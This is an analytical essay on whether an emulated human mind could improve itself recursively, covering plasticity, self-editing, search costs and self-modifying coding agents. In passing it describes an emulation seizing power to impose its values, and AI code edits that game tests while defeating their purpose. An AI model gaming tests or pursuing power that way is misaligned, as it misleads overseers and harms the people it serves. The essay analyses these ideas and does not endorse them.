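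The finding looks less worrying now, because researchers have developed many remedies. Some methods pull a network's connection strengths back towards their starting values. Others, such as Continual Backprop, reset the artificial neurons that contribute least, so that the network always has some fresh ones. *FIRE* (2026) proposes a way to reset connection strengths that aims to restore a network's ability to learn without losing too much of what it knows. The loss of learning ability may also have been partly due to how researchers tested for it. Most experiments switch abruptly from one task to another, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that the problem shrinks when the change is gradual.

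*AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause of the phenomenon as unknown. *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) points out that methods which keep a network able to learn do not stop it from forgetting. Brains evidently balance learning new things and retaining old ones fairly well for about eighty years. The same paper suggests that this balance may explain why, in animals, which neurons respond to a familiar place or smell slowly changes even when the animal's behaviour stays the same.

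This shows that a system can learn well for a long time and then gradually stop, with nothing physically worn out. It doesn't show that the engineer's brain would stop learning at 150. Artificial networks of this kind learn by a different rule, and people in their seventies can still learn new names. If her learning did fade this way, the laboratory could not simply apply the standard remedy of resetting the least useful neurons, because that would be an edit to her brain and some of her memories might depend on those neurons.

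### Whether an emulated mind grows rigid

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson guesses that emulated people would become mentally fragile over time, and that after a few subjective centuries fresh scans of young humans would have to replace them. He bases this guess on a hypothesis that he defends in *Why Does Software Rot?* and applies to brains, software, product designs, species and single cells. The hypothesis is that systems that adapt to one set of circumstances tend to become harder to adapt to another.

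The computer scientist Daniel Lemire objects that some of the most useful software is old and heavily modified. The Linux operating system began as a tool for one type of personal computer and now runs much of the internet, and Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than it was. Hanson replies that people can change a system's content without disturbing the rest, but not its architecture. In his view, Linux has grown so large because its architecture suited the job and nobody had to replace it. An architecture becomes harder to change as people build more content on it.

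It is unclear what counts as architecture in a mind. The engineer could learn Portuguese at 200 without disturbing much else. If she had built two centuries of work on a mistaken idea of how neurons compute, giving it up would be much harder, and she might instead explain away the evidence against it, as many elderly scientists have done within a normal lifetime.

How soon she would reach that point depends on why people become less flexible with age. Reasoning on unfamiliar problems tends to slow from early adulthood, while vocabulary and general knowledge hold up much longer. If the slowing comes from ageing cells and narrowing blood vessels, an emulation can leave those out. If it comes from having already learned so much, emulation wouldn't remove it. The evidence doesn't separate these causes well, because everyone who has lived a long time has also learned a lot. *Book Review* quotes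 figures from Hanson's book on the ages at which artists do their best work, which are roughly 46 to 52 for painters who work by experiment and 24 to 34 for those who start from a concept. Every artist in these figures had an ageing body, so we can't tell from them how well a 150-year-old without one would paint.

The taxi drivers provide a little evidence that some of the drawbacks of learning are reversible. Woollett and Maguire mention that retired drivers showed the opposite pattern in both brain structure and memory, as if the changes had begun to reverse once the drivers no longer needed their mental map. That is encouraging for flexibility, but it presumably also means losing some of the map.

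As a cruder remedy, the laboratory can restore the engineer from the copy it made when she was forty. She would be exactly as flexible as she was then, but she would lose everything she had learned since. Her older self could leave notes, textbooks and advice for her, and she would probably relearn the useful parts much faster than her older self discovered them, just as a student today can learn calculus in a few months when it took mathematicians generations to develop. But each restored engineer would inherit a bigger library and have the same number of flexible years in which to read it, so only the library would improve from one copy to the next. Human civilisation already works roughly this way, and it has done very well, but this differs from a single mind that keeps getting better.

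An employer could start with someone even younger. In *How Culturally Plastic?*, Hanson defends the expectation that people would scan at least dozens of children to supply the emulated economy with flexible minds. The critic Peter McCluskey doubts that human governments would allow it. A scanned child would have more flexible years ahead of her than the engineer, and much more to learn.

### Knowing more and learning better

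All the gains so far come from running the same learning process for longer. A little notation shows what stays fixed. Let w stand for all the engineer's synaptic strengths and e for her latest experience. Her brain updates itself by

w → w + L(w, e; θ)

where L is the learning rule and θ stands for its settings, such as how fast synapses change and how quickly they drift back. A year of study changes w enormously. It mostly leaves L and θ as they were, so she begins her second century with much more knowledge and about the same equipment for acquiring it. For runaway growth, the equipment has to improve too.

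A neuroscientist could object that θ isn't fixed even in ordinary brains. A synapse's recent history affects how readily it changes next, an effect called metaplasticity. In one standard model, a neuron that has been very active needs stronger activity than before to strengthen its synapses. Some evidence also suggests that learning increases the variety of synaptic strengths in use. *Temporal dynamics of learning-promoted synaptic diversity in CA1 pyramidal neurons* (2019) estimates that the information in one part of a rat's hippocampus rose from 5.2 million to 42.1 million bits within ten minutes of training.

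So the line between learning and changing the learning rule is blurred. But metaplasticity follows its own rule, which could be written θ → θ + M(θ, e; φ), and experience doesn't obviously improve φ. In the example above, metaplasticity keeps activity within a workable range. Every healthy person already has it, so the progress of the taxi drivers and the schoolchildren already included whatever it contributes to learning, and that progress did not run away.

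Learning to learn is a better objection. A child who learns to read can then learn from books. An adult who understands statistics can pick up the evidence in medicine or economics much faster than one who doesn't. Both have become better at learning without any change in L or θ, because the new methods are stored in w like any other knowledge. Artificial systems can also learn to learn surprisingly well. A large language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Training by one simple rule has, in effect, produced a second, much faster learning process inside the network.

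So a fixed learning rule doesn't by itself set a low limit on how well the engineer could learn. Over two centuries she might find study methods that no human has had time to develop, and evidence from people who live for eighty years can't rule that out. That evidence does show that the gains from new methods tend to be large at first and later confined to particular subjects. Learning to read helps with almost every subject, but a person can do it only once. Statistics helps with fewer subjects, and a good notation for knots helps mainly with knots. If no method as general as reading remains to be found, the engineer will keep learning at about the same rate, however many years she has.

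She also couldn't change most of what limits her through learning alone. Practice can teach her to take better notes, but it can't let her choose how many receptors a synapse adds after she has a good idea, or how much of the day's work her hippocampus keeps overnight. Those settings are numbers in a file on the host computer, and she would have to edit that file to change them.

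## How an emulated mind could change itself on purpose

Everyone alive has a brain that learns, but this has not led to runaway growth in anyone's ability. A case for runaway growth therefore has to identify something that an emulated person can do and a living one can't. In most published arguments, this is editing one's own brain. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, recounts one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an emulation discovers how to enhance its own intelligence, uses the gain to enhance it further, and eventually imposes its values on everyone else. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that people have already improved themselves recursively to a limited extent, since new technologies and better organisation help them develop still better ones. But the core of the human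 brain has stayed the same, and an emulated person could edit it.

### What a mind could gain by editing itself

Sotala expects gains from better algorithms, new mental modules and altered motivation. A better algorithm, or step-by-step method of calculation, can improve performance more than faster hardware. Sotala cites a test problem in production planning on which performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

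An AI built from standard algorithms could read about an improved version of one and swap it in. The engineer would find this harder, because her emulation involves algorithms at two levels. Programmers can improve the algorithm the host computer uses to simulate neurons, but that only runs the same thoughts faster or with less computing power. The simulated neurons carry out other algorithms, such as those for recognising a face or following an argument. Nobody has written those down, so she can't look up a better version. For emulated people, Sotala suggests the less ambitious approach of imitating the effects of drugs, surgery and genetic engineering.

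A mental module is a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information, such as faces or speech. It can outperform general reasoning because it exploits regularities in its subject. The visual system, for example, recognises a blue cup as blue in both yellow and red light. Sotala describes a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for a "codic cortex", a module for computer code. Someone with a codic cortex would see at a glance that two programs calculate the same series of numbers, even if one uses a loop and the other a function that calls itself. Sotala adds that improving a module that designs other modules would have a disproportionate effect. Such a module could help to design its own successor, but nobody knows how to build one for a human brain.

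Altering motivation is a more modest idea. People put things off, get bored and burn out, and Sotala suggests that an editor could remove the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. The engineer would then get more out of the ability she already has. Shulman thinks that keeping emulated workers at their peak might multiply their output severalfold on short tasks, but that this might be a one-time gain.

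### Access without understanding

Sotala adds that a mind that wants to modify itself must understand its own architecture well enough to know which changes are sensible. Designers can make an AI easy to understand and give it its own design documents to read. Sotala warns that emulated people may find their own minds harder to understand, especially if brains can be copied before neuroscientists fully understand them.

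If a brain is emulated, this will quite likely happen before anyone knows how to improve one, because copying a brain takes much less understanding. The blog post *highlighted passages from bostroms* (2016) quotes Bostrom's description of emulation as "barefaced plagiarism", which requires knowledge of the brain's basic elements but not of how human cognition works. Similarly, someone could copy out a Hungarian novel without knowing any Hungarian, but they would have to learn the language to improve the novel.

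The rule f that Sandberg and Bostrom use to define emulation makes the difference more precise. It gives the brain's next state from its present one, and modellers can build it largely from local rules, such as how one type of synapse responds to a spike. They can test each local rule on a few cells in a dish. An editor who changes f to f + δ needs to know something else, which is whether

A(f + δ) > A(f)

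where A is the engineer's ability over, say, the following year. At 10,000 steps a second, a year takes about 300 billion steps, and her ability depends on what all her synapses do together over that time. No test in a dish will reveal it.

The engineer would have the complete wiring diagram, the strength of every synapse and a record of every spike. Researchers can likewise read every weight and every intermediate value in a large language model, but they can still explain only part of what it does. Training against measured scores has nonetheless improved these models a great deal, so trial and error can replace some understanding. The engineer could try her edits on copies of herself, but someone would still have to decide which changes to try.

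### From a dose of caffeine to a new brain region

Shulman lists drugs, neurosurgery and genetic changes among the interventions that an edit could mimic. Drugs are probably the easiest to mimic, because pharmacologists already know roughly what many of them do. Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking receptors for adenosine, a chemical that builds up in the brain during the day and causes sleepiness. A drug at concentration C occupies a share C/(C + K) of its receptors, where K is the concentration that occupies half of them. At three times K, it occupies 75 per cent. To imitate that dose, an engineer would find every adenosine receptor in her model and reduce its effect to a quarter. Unlike someone who swallows caffeine, she could confine the change to one brain region and undo it instantly.

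She could do this only if her emulation included adenosine. If it tracked only spikes and synaptic strengths, she would have to work out the drug's effect on firing and impose that instead. The benefit might also wear off. Rodents that receive caffeine regularly grow extra adenosine receptors, and an accurate emulation of a brain that adapts this way would do the same. Blocking the adaptation would take another edit, which would have its own side effects.

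The engineer can easily imitate surgical cuts by setting a group of synapses to zero, and she can restore them later. But surgeons usually remove brain tissue because it is diseased, and hers is healthy. Genetic changes are harder to imitate. An edit could mimic a gene that affects the adult brain, for example by slowing the breakdown of dopamine. But Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, notes that much of the variation in human cognitive ability arises through early brain development, which makes large enhancements tricky in adult brains. The laboratory scanned the engineer when she was forty, so giving her model a gene that helps to build a better cortex in the womb would do little. She would have to work out how the gene would have changed her wiring and make those changes directly, without losing what her existing wiring stores.

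A global parameter, such as the rate at which all her synapses learn, takes even less typing than a drug. She could double one number. To know whether she should, she would need to know what the old value was protecting. In a very simple model, each new experience e moves a stored value m a fraction η of the way towards itself:

m → m + η(e − m)

After n further experiences, the share of the original value that remains is (1 − η)ⁿ, where η is the learning rate. After 100 experiences, 37 per cent is left if η is 0.01, but only 13 per cent if η is 0.02. An emulated person who doubled her learning rate this way would learn twice as much from each new experience but lose the old ones much faster. Real brains reduce this conflict by learning quickly in the hippocampus and slowly in the cortex, so doubling every rate at once might also disrupt how the two regions divide the work. The edit could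 easily seem successful at first, because she would notice what she had just learned before she noticed what she had forgotten.

Adding neurons might let her hold more ideas in mind at once, which study alone can't do. Sotala cites correlations between brain size and intelligence in rats, in humans and across species as evidence that a larger brain would help. But the correlation in humans is modest, and people with larger brains grew up with them. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online discussion, explains that adding neurons is easier in software because a programmer only adds entries to a list, while a surgeon would have to weave long nerve fibres through living tissue and supply the graft with blood.

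But someone has to choose what to put in the new entries. Enlarging the engineer's neocortex by 1 per cent would add about 160 million neurons and 1.6 trillion synapses, and each synapse would need a sending neuron, a receiving neuron and a starting strength. If she chose these at random, the new cells might add only noise, or enough excitation to start a seizure. If she started with very weak connections and let her learning rules strengthen the useful ones, the new tissue might take years to become useful. It might also fail to improve her working memory. Psychologists disagree about what limits working memory, and if the limit comes from ideas interfering with one another, adding neurons wired in the same way may not reduce the interference.

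She could attach conventional software, such as a calculator or a database, instead of inventing new tissue. She can already use a computer in her simulated workshop, but a direct link would send the program's output to chosen neurons as spikes and read her requests from other neurons. The discussion of emulation's malleability suggests that, if the link is fast enough, observers should assess the person and the software as one system. By that measure, she might quickly become superhuman at arithmetic and chess.

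To build the link, someone would have to learn how her particular brain represents a request and an answer. Existing brain implants do something similar for movement and speech by training a program on the user's own signals. Abstract thought will probably be harder. The gain could also be small. If she spends an hour on a problem and five minutes of it typing and reading, an instant link makes her about 9 per cent faster. The link would help more if she could consult the database hundreds of times during a single thought. A faulty answer would then be harder to catch, since it might feel like something she remembered, and people rarely check their memories against a second source.

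The most ambitious edit would replace a whole region with something better. Sotala mentions research on prostheses for the hippocampus and the cerebellum, but a prosthesis aims to restore a lost function. An improved hippocampus would have to do more than the original while sending signals that the rest of her brain could still interpret. Her cortex has had forty years to learn what the old signals meant. If the new region used a different code, she might still have all her memories but be unable to recall any of them. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that a change in one place can break something far away.

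### How easily a brain could be improved

The person who opened the discussion of malleability expects emulations to be "very easy to change, alter and improve", mainly because of how easy it would be to run experiments on them. An experimenter could make any neuron fire at any moment, set the number of receptors on any cell, and run thousands or billions of trials automatically. They forecast that this would soon reveal how the brain's structure produces its functions, and that designers could then build better brains. They also note that people survive small strokes, so a brain can tolerate some interference.

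*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an assessment posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, is much more pessimistic. It distinguishes the fast activity of neurons, which seems robust, from the slower rules of learning, which seem delicate. Patients can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak. But common antidepressants change how people process emotion, and a difference of a single amino acid in COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, measurably affects cognitive style. The assessment argues that if such small biochemical changes alter personality and cognition, making someone substantially smarter is "a far larger intervention". Its author doubts that anyone could easily interpret the effects.

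These examples show that small edits can have large effects, but very few of the small changes people have tried make a healthy person much cleverer, and many do harm. Shulman, who takes enhancement seriously, also expects most experimental alterations to leave emulations impaired or mentally ill, and only some to make them more productive.

Drugs reach the whole brain at once, though, while an edit could affect one type of synapse in one region. The range of human ability also shows that a brain can be far more capable than average and still be sane. The engineer might therefore have a good chance of approaching the most capable people who have ever lived, if she could work out how their brains differ from hers. Beyond that level she would have no example to copy. Chalmers mentions the possibility that humans are at a local maximum of intelligence, with no easy path from minds like theirs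 to better ones. He finds this implausible, but nobody has tested it.

Evolution provides another reason for caution. If a simple change could make people much more intelligent without drawbacks, it would probably have evolved already. This idea is called Algernon's law, after the mouse in a Daniel Keyes story whose enhanced intelligence doesn't last. *Algernon's Law* replies that designers can combine changes that are each harmful alone but compensate for one another, which evolution would take far too long to assemble. For example, a faster learning rate alone would erode the engineer's old memories, and stronger protection for those memories alone would make her rigid, but together they might let her learn faster and forget no more than before.

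The same passage notes that what benefits our genes does not always benefit us. This reply is stronger for an emulation than for a living person. A bigger brain uses more energy and makes childbirth more dangerous, but neither problem would matter to the engineer, so some improvements that evolution selected against may be open to her. She would still have to tell them apart from changes that evolution selected against because they drive people mad.

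### Help from outside

The engineer need not discover the missing neuroscience herself, because AI systems outside the simulation could do the research and send her finished edits. The 2026 assessment predicts that AI able to do most human intellectual work will arrive before human brain emulation does, so this help would probably be available from the start. It would make self-editing much more feasible, since an AI with a good theory of the cortex could tell her where to put the 1.6 trillion synapses.

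But she would then no longer be improving herself. Suppose an AI system sends her one edit a month, and each makes her a little more able. If the laboratory paused her for a year, the system would keep producing edits at the same rate. Her gains would not speed up the next edit, so her improvement would not be recursive. If she joined the research and did 5 per cent of it, doubling her ability would raise the total output by only 5 per cent.

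This arrangement could still lead to runaway growth, but in the AI systems, with the engineer as one of their projects. According to the assessment, AI systems are easier to improve than emulated people, so a developer who wanted a more capable mind would have little reason to start with hers unless an agreement had stopped further work on AI. Someone might still choose her because they cared about her or trusted a human mind more.

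Heavy editing may also change what kind of system is growing. Salamon warns that brains "can become inhuman fast" once editing begins. The discussion of malleability concludes that a sufficiently altered emulation is no longer an emulation but a "neuromorphic" system, one that borrows from the brain's design. Runaway growth doesn't require her to stay the same person, but if her replacement regions do all the important work, the growth has little to do with her having started as a copy of a brain.

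### Feeling successful

Some edits would make the engineer feel that she was achieving her goals when she was not. Sotala calls this kind of self-modification wireheading. In Sotala's example, an emulated person who is distressed that friends are dying creates a delusion that those friends are still alive. Afterwards, the person may not want to repair the damage, because nothing seems wrong to them.

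An emulated engineer who edits her own brain to become cleverer can mistake added confidence for added ability. The feelings of insight and confidence both depend on brain activity that she can edit. Suppose her ability starts at 100 on some scale, and she judges each edit by how clearly she seems to think. If an edit lowers her ability by 5 points but adds 10 to her confidence, she feels 5 points better and keeps it. After ten such edits, she believes her ability is 150 when it is actually 50. This can happen even if she is honest and hardworking, as long as she trusts her own impression of her work.

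Tests that she can't edit would catch a decline this large, and Sotala suggests testing modified copies intensively. Sotala also mentions formally proving that a change leaves a mind's goals intact. This could work for an AI with explicitly stated goals, but the engineer's goals are spread across her synapses, and nobody has written them down in a form that a proof could use.

Even removing boredom and fatigue carries some of this risk. Boredom makes people abandon unpromising projects. Without it, the engineer might work contentedly for ten years on a theory she would otherwise have dropped in a month. Shulman adds that emulations competing for work might face pressure to adopt edits that raise productivity at some risk of insanity or changed values, because those who refused could no longer afford the hardware they run on.

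Koene (2011) argues in *Embracing competitive developments* that some thinking beings will learn to modify their own reward mechanisms, and sees evidence that humans have already begun. But a being without a fixed purpose based on its own drives may turn to nihilism, and Koene thinks a thinking being in a competitive world most needs a consistent reward system geared to survival. The engineer wants to be cleverer partly because she enjoys solving hard problems. If she can get that enjoyment by changing a few receptor numbers, she may lose interest in the problems and stop improving herself.

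## Finding good changes among too many possible ones

Even if the engineer keeps her interest in hard problems and has permission to edit any number in her brain model, she still has to decide which numbers to change. Someone might argue that she could find good changes by trial and error. Her brain is one of a great many possible arrangements of synapses, so it is unlikely to be the best. Evolution produced human brains without understanding anything. On this view, a mind with backups, fast hardware and no natural lifespan should be able to do something similar, trying combinations and keeping whatever works until it finds a better brain.

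She may well be right that a better brain exists. The difficulty is how long "eventually" would be.

### The number of possible brains

If each synapse can take one of 26 distinguishable sizes, as measurements in rats suggest, two synapses have 26 × 26 = 676 possible settings. For 170 trillion synapses, the total is 26 to the power 1.7 × 10¹⁴, or about 10 to the power 2.4 × 10¹⁴, a number with about 240 trillion digits. If every atom in the observable universe had tested a trillion settings a second since the Big Bang, together they would have tested about 10¹¹⁰.

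So nobody will ever try all the settings. Better brains could still be within reach, because the number of better settings may also be enormous. Even if only one setting in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ were better than the engineer's present one, there would be too many better settings to count, but she would never find one by picking at random.

The number of possible changes matters less than whether a small change gives a usable hint about where to look next. Imagine a lock with 100 dials, each with 26 letters, which has about 3 × 10¹⁴¹ combinations. If the lock gives no sign until every dial is right, a thief may have to try them all. If a display shows how many dials are right, the thief can set them one at a time and needs at most 2,500 turns.

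The engineer can also choose a smaller space to search. Evolution altered a genome of about 3 billion letters, which influences how a brain grows and learns, rather than adjusting human synapses one by one. She could likewise search over, say, 1,000 settings that apply throughout her brain, such as learning rates and receptor densities. With ten values for each setting, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, but only 9,000 ways to change a single setting. Whether 9,000 trials would be enough depends on whether improvements can come one at a time. If two changes help only in combination, testing either alone gives no hint, as with the silent lock.

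### Four ways to search

The crudest method is to try changes blindly. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a version for computer programs that considers every possible program up to some length and selects one that provably improves on the present one. This method is certain to find a better program if one exists within the limit, but it requires far too much computation to be practical.

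Evolution does better because it builds on partial success. It makes small random changes, keeps the variants that do well, and varies those again. It needs a way to tell better variants from worse ones, but no theory. However, it can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse even though some large change would make them better.

Gradient methods find out which way to move every setting at once. If A is ability and wᵢ is the strength of synapse i, the slope ∂A/∂wᵢ measures how much A changes when wᵢ increases slightly. A gradient method then makes the change

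wᵢ → wᵢ + η ∂A/∂wᵢ

for every synapse together, where η is a small step size. Measuring the slopes by experiment would take a separate test for each of 170 trillion synapses. Backpropagation, the method that trains most modern neural networks, calculates all of them in one backward pass through the network, at roughly the cost of running it a few times. That is why engineers can train networks with hundreds of billions of connections.

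Gradients would be hard to use on an emulated brain. Neurons either fire or don't, so a tiny change in a synapse often has no effect and occasionally adds or removes a whole spike. Researchers can work around this with approximations. Chaos is probably a bigger problem. If a small disturbance grew by 1 per cent at each step, it would be about 10⁴³ times larger after 10,000 steps, which is one second of simulated time. A slope calculated over a year of the engineer's life would be meaningless. Gradients might still help with brief tasks that have known answers, like the sums that a network with a fly's wiring learned. Getting better at research takes longer, and the method would also have to leave her memories intact.

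Informed design starts from a theory of what the settings do. A pharmacologist who wants to keep someone awake first tries drugs that act on adenosine receptors and ignores nearly everything else in the brain. Nobody has a comparably good theory of intelligence, though one might replace trillions of trials.

### What "no free lunch" does and doesn't rule out

Yampolskiy also argues that the no-free-lunch theorems make a universal search through possible minds infeasible. Roughly, under these theorems, all search methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely.

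Suppose there are three possible edits, A, B and C, and each either helps or harms. That gives eight combinations of outcomes, all equally likely. The engineer tests A and finds that it helps, which leaves four combinations. B helps in two of them and harms in the other two, so she has learned nothing about B, even if B is almost the same edit as A. Searching near past successes therefore works no better here than searching near past failures.

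Real brains are not like this. If cutting a receptor's effect by 50 per cent keeps someone alert, cutting it by 51 per cent probably does too. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that the theorems don't claim that all problems are equally likely in the real world. Equal weighting is a tool for proving things about search. For a search method and a range of possible problems f, the expected performance is

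Σ P(f) × (performance of the method on f)

where P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f. A method does well if it suits the problems that are likely to come up. The theorems therefore leave self-improvement possible, and Yampolskiy's objection holds only for a searcher with no information about which minds are better. The engineer has a working brain to start from and a library of neuroscience.

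Wolpert adds, however, that the world having structure doesn't by itself justify any particular search method. The method has to fit the structure that is actually there. A method that is excellent at improving computer code could be poor at improving a cortex, and the only way to find out would be to try it on one.

### The price of repeating evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, so the computing power needed to simulate it gives some idea of what a search without understanding might require. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate this for all the nervous systems involved. They take 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each and multiply by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at any time. To simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴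 operations a second, depending on how much detail each neuron requires. (Their figures for computation per neuron seem to put the low end nearer 10³⁴, but the difference hardly matters at this scale.) Today's fastest supercomputers perform about 10¹⁸ operations a second, so even the low estimate would take them ten trillion years.

A deliberate search could be far more efficient than natural selection, which repeatedly tests reliably lethal mutations, drives arms races between parasites and immune systems, and often favours brains that use less energy over cleverer ones. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding these inefficiencies could cut the computation needed by many orders of magnitude, but they can't say whether by 5, 10 or 25. They add that testing the variants is typically the part of an evolutionary search that takes the most computation.

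Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, works out the cost in energy instead. If a search runs for g generations with p individuals in each, and simulating and testing one individual takes energy e, the total is

E = gpe

Winfield estimates that simulating a creature with a brain as complex as a human's would take 0.1 exajoules (e), enough energy to feed a living human for about 30 million years. He multiplies this by a million to cover generations, populations, competing species and failed runs. The result is 100,000 exajoules, or nearly 200 years of the world's energy use at the 2010 rate. Both inputs are uncertain. The energy per creature is extrapolated from a simulated worm with 302 neurons, and better hardware could reduce it enormously. Winfield considers the factor of a million very optimistic, so it may be too low.

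Since the engineer would not have to start with worms, a fairer comparison might be the last six million years, in which brains roughly like a chimpanzee's evolved into human ones. With a new generation every 25 years and 100,000 individuals in each, that is about 24 billion lives. If each trial took twenty years of subjective time, twenty emulations running at five times human speed would need nearly 5 billion years. This estimate is crude, since evolution was not a search for intelligence and the engineer could use much shorter tests. But she would still need to cut the time by many orders of magnitude, and most of that reduction would have to come from knowing which changes to try or from testing them with less computation.

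We also can't infer that the path is smooth from the fact that evolution followed it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone who wonders about this must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that happens on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. They find that evidence from other species rules out many, but not all, of the ways intelligence could be that hard to evolve. Even if the path from apes to humans was smooth, it might not stay smooth just beyond human intelligence.

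### Copy, alter, test, delete

Shulman describes how emulations could run a much more efficient search. The search would test thousands or millions of copies of one emulated worker, each with a different education or a different alteration to its brain model. It would use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest to free the hardware. Some discoveries would work only in that person's brain, while others would carry over to unrelated emulations.

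The copies have a large statistical advantage over the volunteers in a drug trial, because they start out identical. In an ordinary trial, a small benefit is hard to see among the differences between people. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 (σ/d)²

where σ is the usual spread in scores and d is the benefit that the researchers hope to detect. IQ scores have a spread of 15 points, so detecting a gain of two points takes about 900 people in each group. If identical copies differed by only three points, through luck and small differences in experience, 36 would do. The result would apply to only one person, but that is enough for an engineer who wants to improve herself.

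The procedure's main weakness is that short tests miss harm that builds up slowly. If a learning rule strengthens synapses by 0.1 per cent too much every day, they are only 3 per cent too strong after a month, and a copy might still pass every test, but the damage over ten years is severe. Longer tests catch more of these faults, but they take more computation and delay the next generation.

Undetected faults can also pile up. Yampolskiy compares them to mutations. Errors that do no immediate damage, he writes, are very hard to detect and may build on one another until the system breaks down or misjudges its successors. If each accepted edit had a 5 per cent chance of carrying a hidden fault, the chance of at least one after twenty edits would be 64 per cent. The engineer could restore an old backup, but she would have to notice that something was wrong and work out which backup was still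 sound.

There is also a moral objection, because most of the copies might end up damaged, and each one remembers the engineer's life and presumably wants to go on living. Shulman's procedure works best with people who are willing to be deleted for the good of the group. The engineer may agree to this beforehand and feel differently when she wakes up as one of the copies.

### A thousand candidate edits

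Suppose neuroscientists have given the engineer a list of 1,000 edits that might help. She tests each one on a copy of herself for a subjective month. At five times human speed, a month takes six days, or 144 hours. If running an emulation costs $40,000 an hour, each test costs about $5.8 million. The speed and the price are assumptions that depend on the hardware.

With twenty emulations running in parallel, she can complete about 1,200 tests a year. She gets through her list in ten months, for $5.8 billion, which a rich company or government could afford. But some edits may help only in pairs, such as a faster learning rate together with stronger protection for old memories. A list of 1,000 edits contains

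1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs

and testing them all would take some 400 years and $2.9 trillion. Testing every set of three would take more than 130,000 years.

Even this assumes that one copy per edit is enough, which is true only if the effects are large. If she needed 36 copies to detect each gain of two points, testing the single edits alone would take about thirty years. Some edits would also appear to help by chance. Suppose ten of the 1,000 edits really help and the tests detect eight of them. If the other 990 do nothing but 2.5 per cent of them look good by luck, about 25 of the 33 apparent improvements will be false. She can remove most of the false ones by testing all 33 again before installing any.

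She could test pairs faster by applying ten edits to each copy, which would cover 45 pairs in one test. With perfect planning, about 11,000 tests would cover every pair, and they would take nine years instead of 400. But if one edit in ten is disabling, only 35 per cent of the copies would have no disabling edits, and she would learn little from the rest about their other edits.

A good theory would help much more. If it reduced the list from 1,000 edits to the 20 most promising, the number of pairs would fall by a factor of more than 2,600, to 190, and she could test them in two months for about $1.1 billion.

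She could also use a cheap proxy, a quick test that predicts the result of a longer one. A test lasting one subjective hour would take twelve minutes and cost $8,000. Twenty emulations could screen all 499,500 pairs in about seven months for $4 billion, and then she could test the best hundred for the full month. AI researchers already use similar shortcuts. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) identifies testing each change as a bottleneck and removes it by having a language model judge proposed changes in pairs. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) deals with more expensive tests, each of which requires training a whole model. Its system learns from predicted gains and uses a small number of real runs to keep the predictions accurate.

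The engineer's success would depend heavily on the quality of the proxy. An hour is long enough to measure alertness, memory span and speed at puzzles, but too short to show whether she can learn a new field or drop a bad idea. Selecting the top hundred out of half a million pairs on an hour's performance might mostly find changes that make her temporarily more alert, as strong coffee would. *SpecBench* (2026) describes a similar danger in AI systems that write code. An edit can introduce a trick that passes the tests while violating their purpose, and repeated selection can amplify such tricks.

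### Programs that search over their own code

Some AI systems already improve themselves by this kind of search. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to work on software, including its own code. In each round, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions, tending to favour those that scored well and had few descendants. That agent wrote a modified version of itself, which the system tested on programming tasks and added to the archive if it could still edit code.

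Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Most of the edits were ones a sensible programmer might make. One version could replace part of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and others made several attempts at a problem and chose the best.

In a comparison run where the original agent made all the modifications, so that improved agents could not improve their successors, the SWE-bench score still reached 39 per cent. Search by a fixed improver would therefore have produced well over half of the gain. When the system kept only its latest working version instead of an archive, the score reached just 23 per cent. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored worse than their parents, which a search that accepted only immediate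 improvements would have discarded. An emulated engineer might also need to keep an archive of her copies, including some that seemed like failures.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also lets the system rewrite the procedure that produces its modifications. The system ran for 100 rounds on two tasks: predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and writing the reward functions that train a simulated four-legged robot. On new papers, the typical accuracy rose from 0 to 71 per cent. The first agent scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so these figures exaggerate the gain. On a new robot task, the score rose from 0.060 to 0.372.

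Zhang and colleagues then moved the evolved improver to an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept it fixed for 50 rounds, and it produced graders with a typical accuracy of about 63 per cent, while the original improver typically produced graders that scored zero. The evolved improver had acquired methods that help with almost any search, such as keeping records of what had worked. Its advantage was smaller in a longer run of 200 rounds, in which the improvers could also change. Systems that began with an evolved improver reached 64 per cent and those that began from scratch reached 61, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

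These systems had several advantages that the engineer would lack. The first is that they cost far less to run. A full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost $22,000, or $275 for each new agent. One of the engineer's month-long tests costs about 21,000 times as much. A 100-round run of *Hyperagents* on papers and robots used about 84 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), more than half of them for testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine also saved money by testing in stages. Each agent first attempted ten tasks, and only the more promising agents went on to larger sets.

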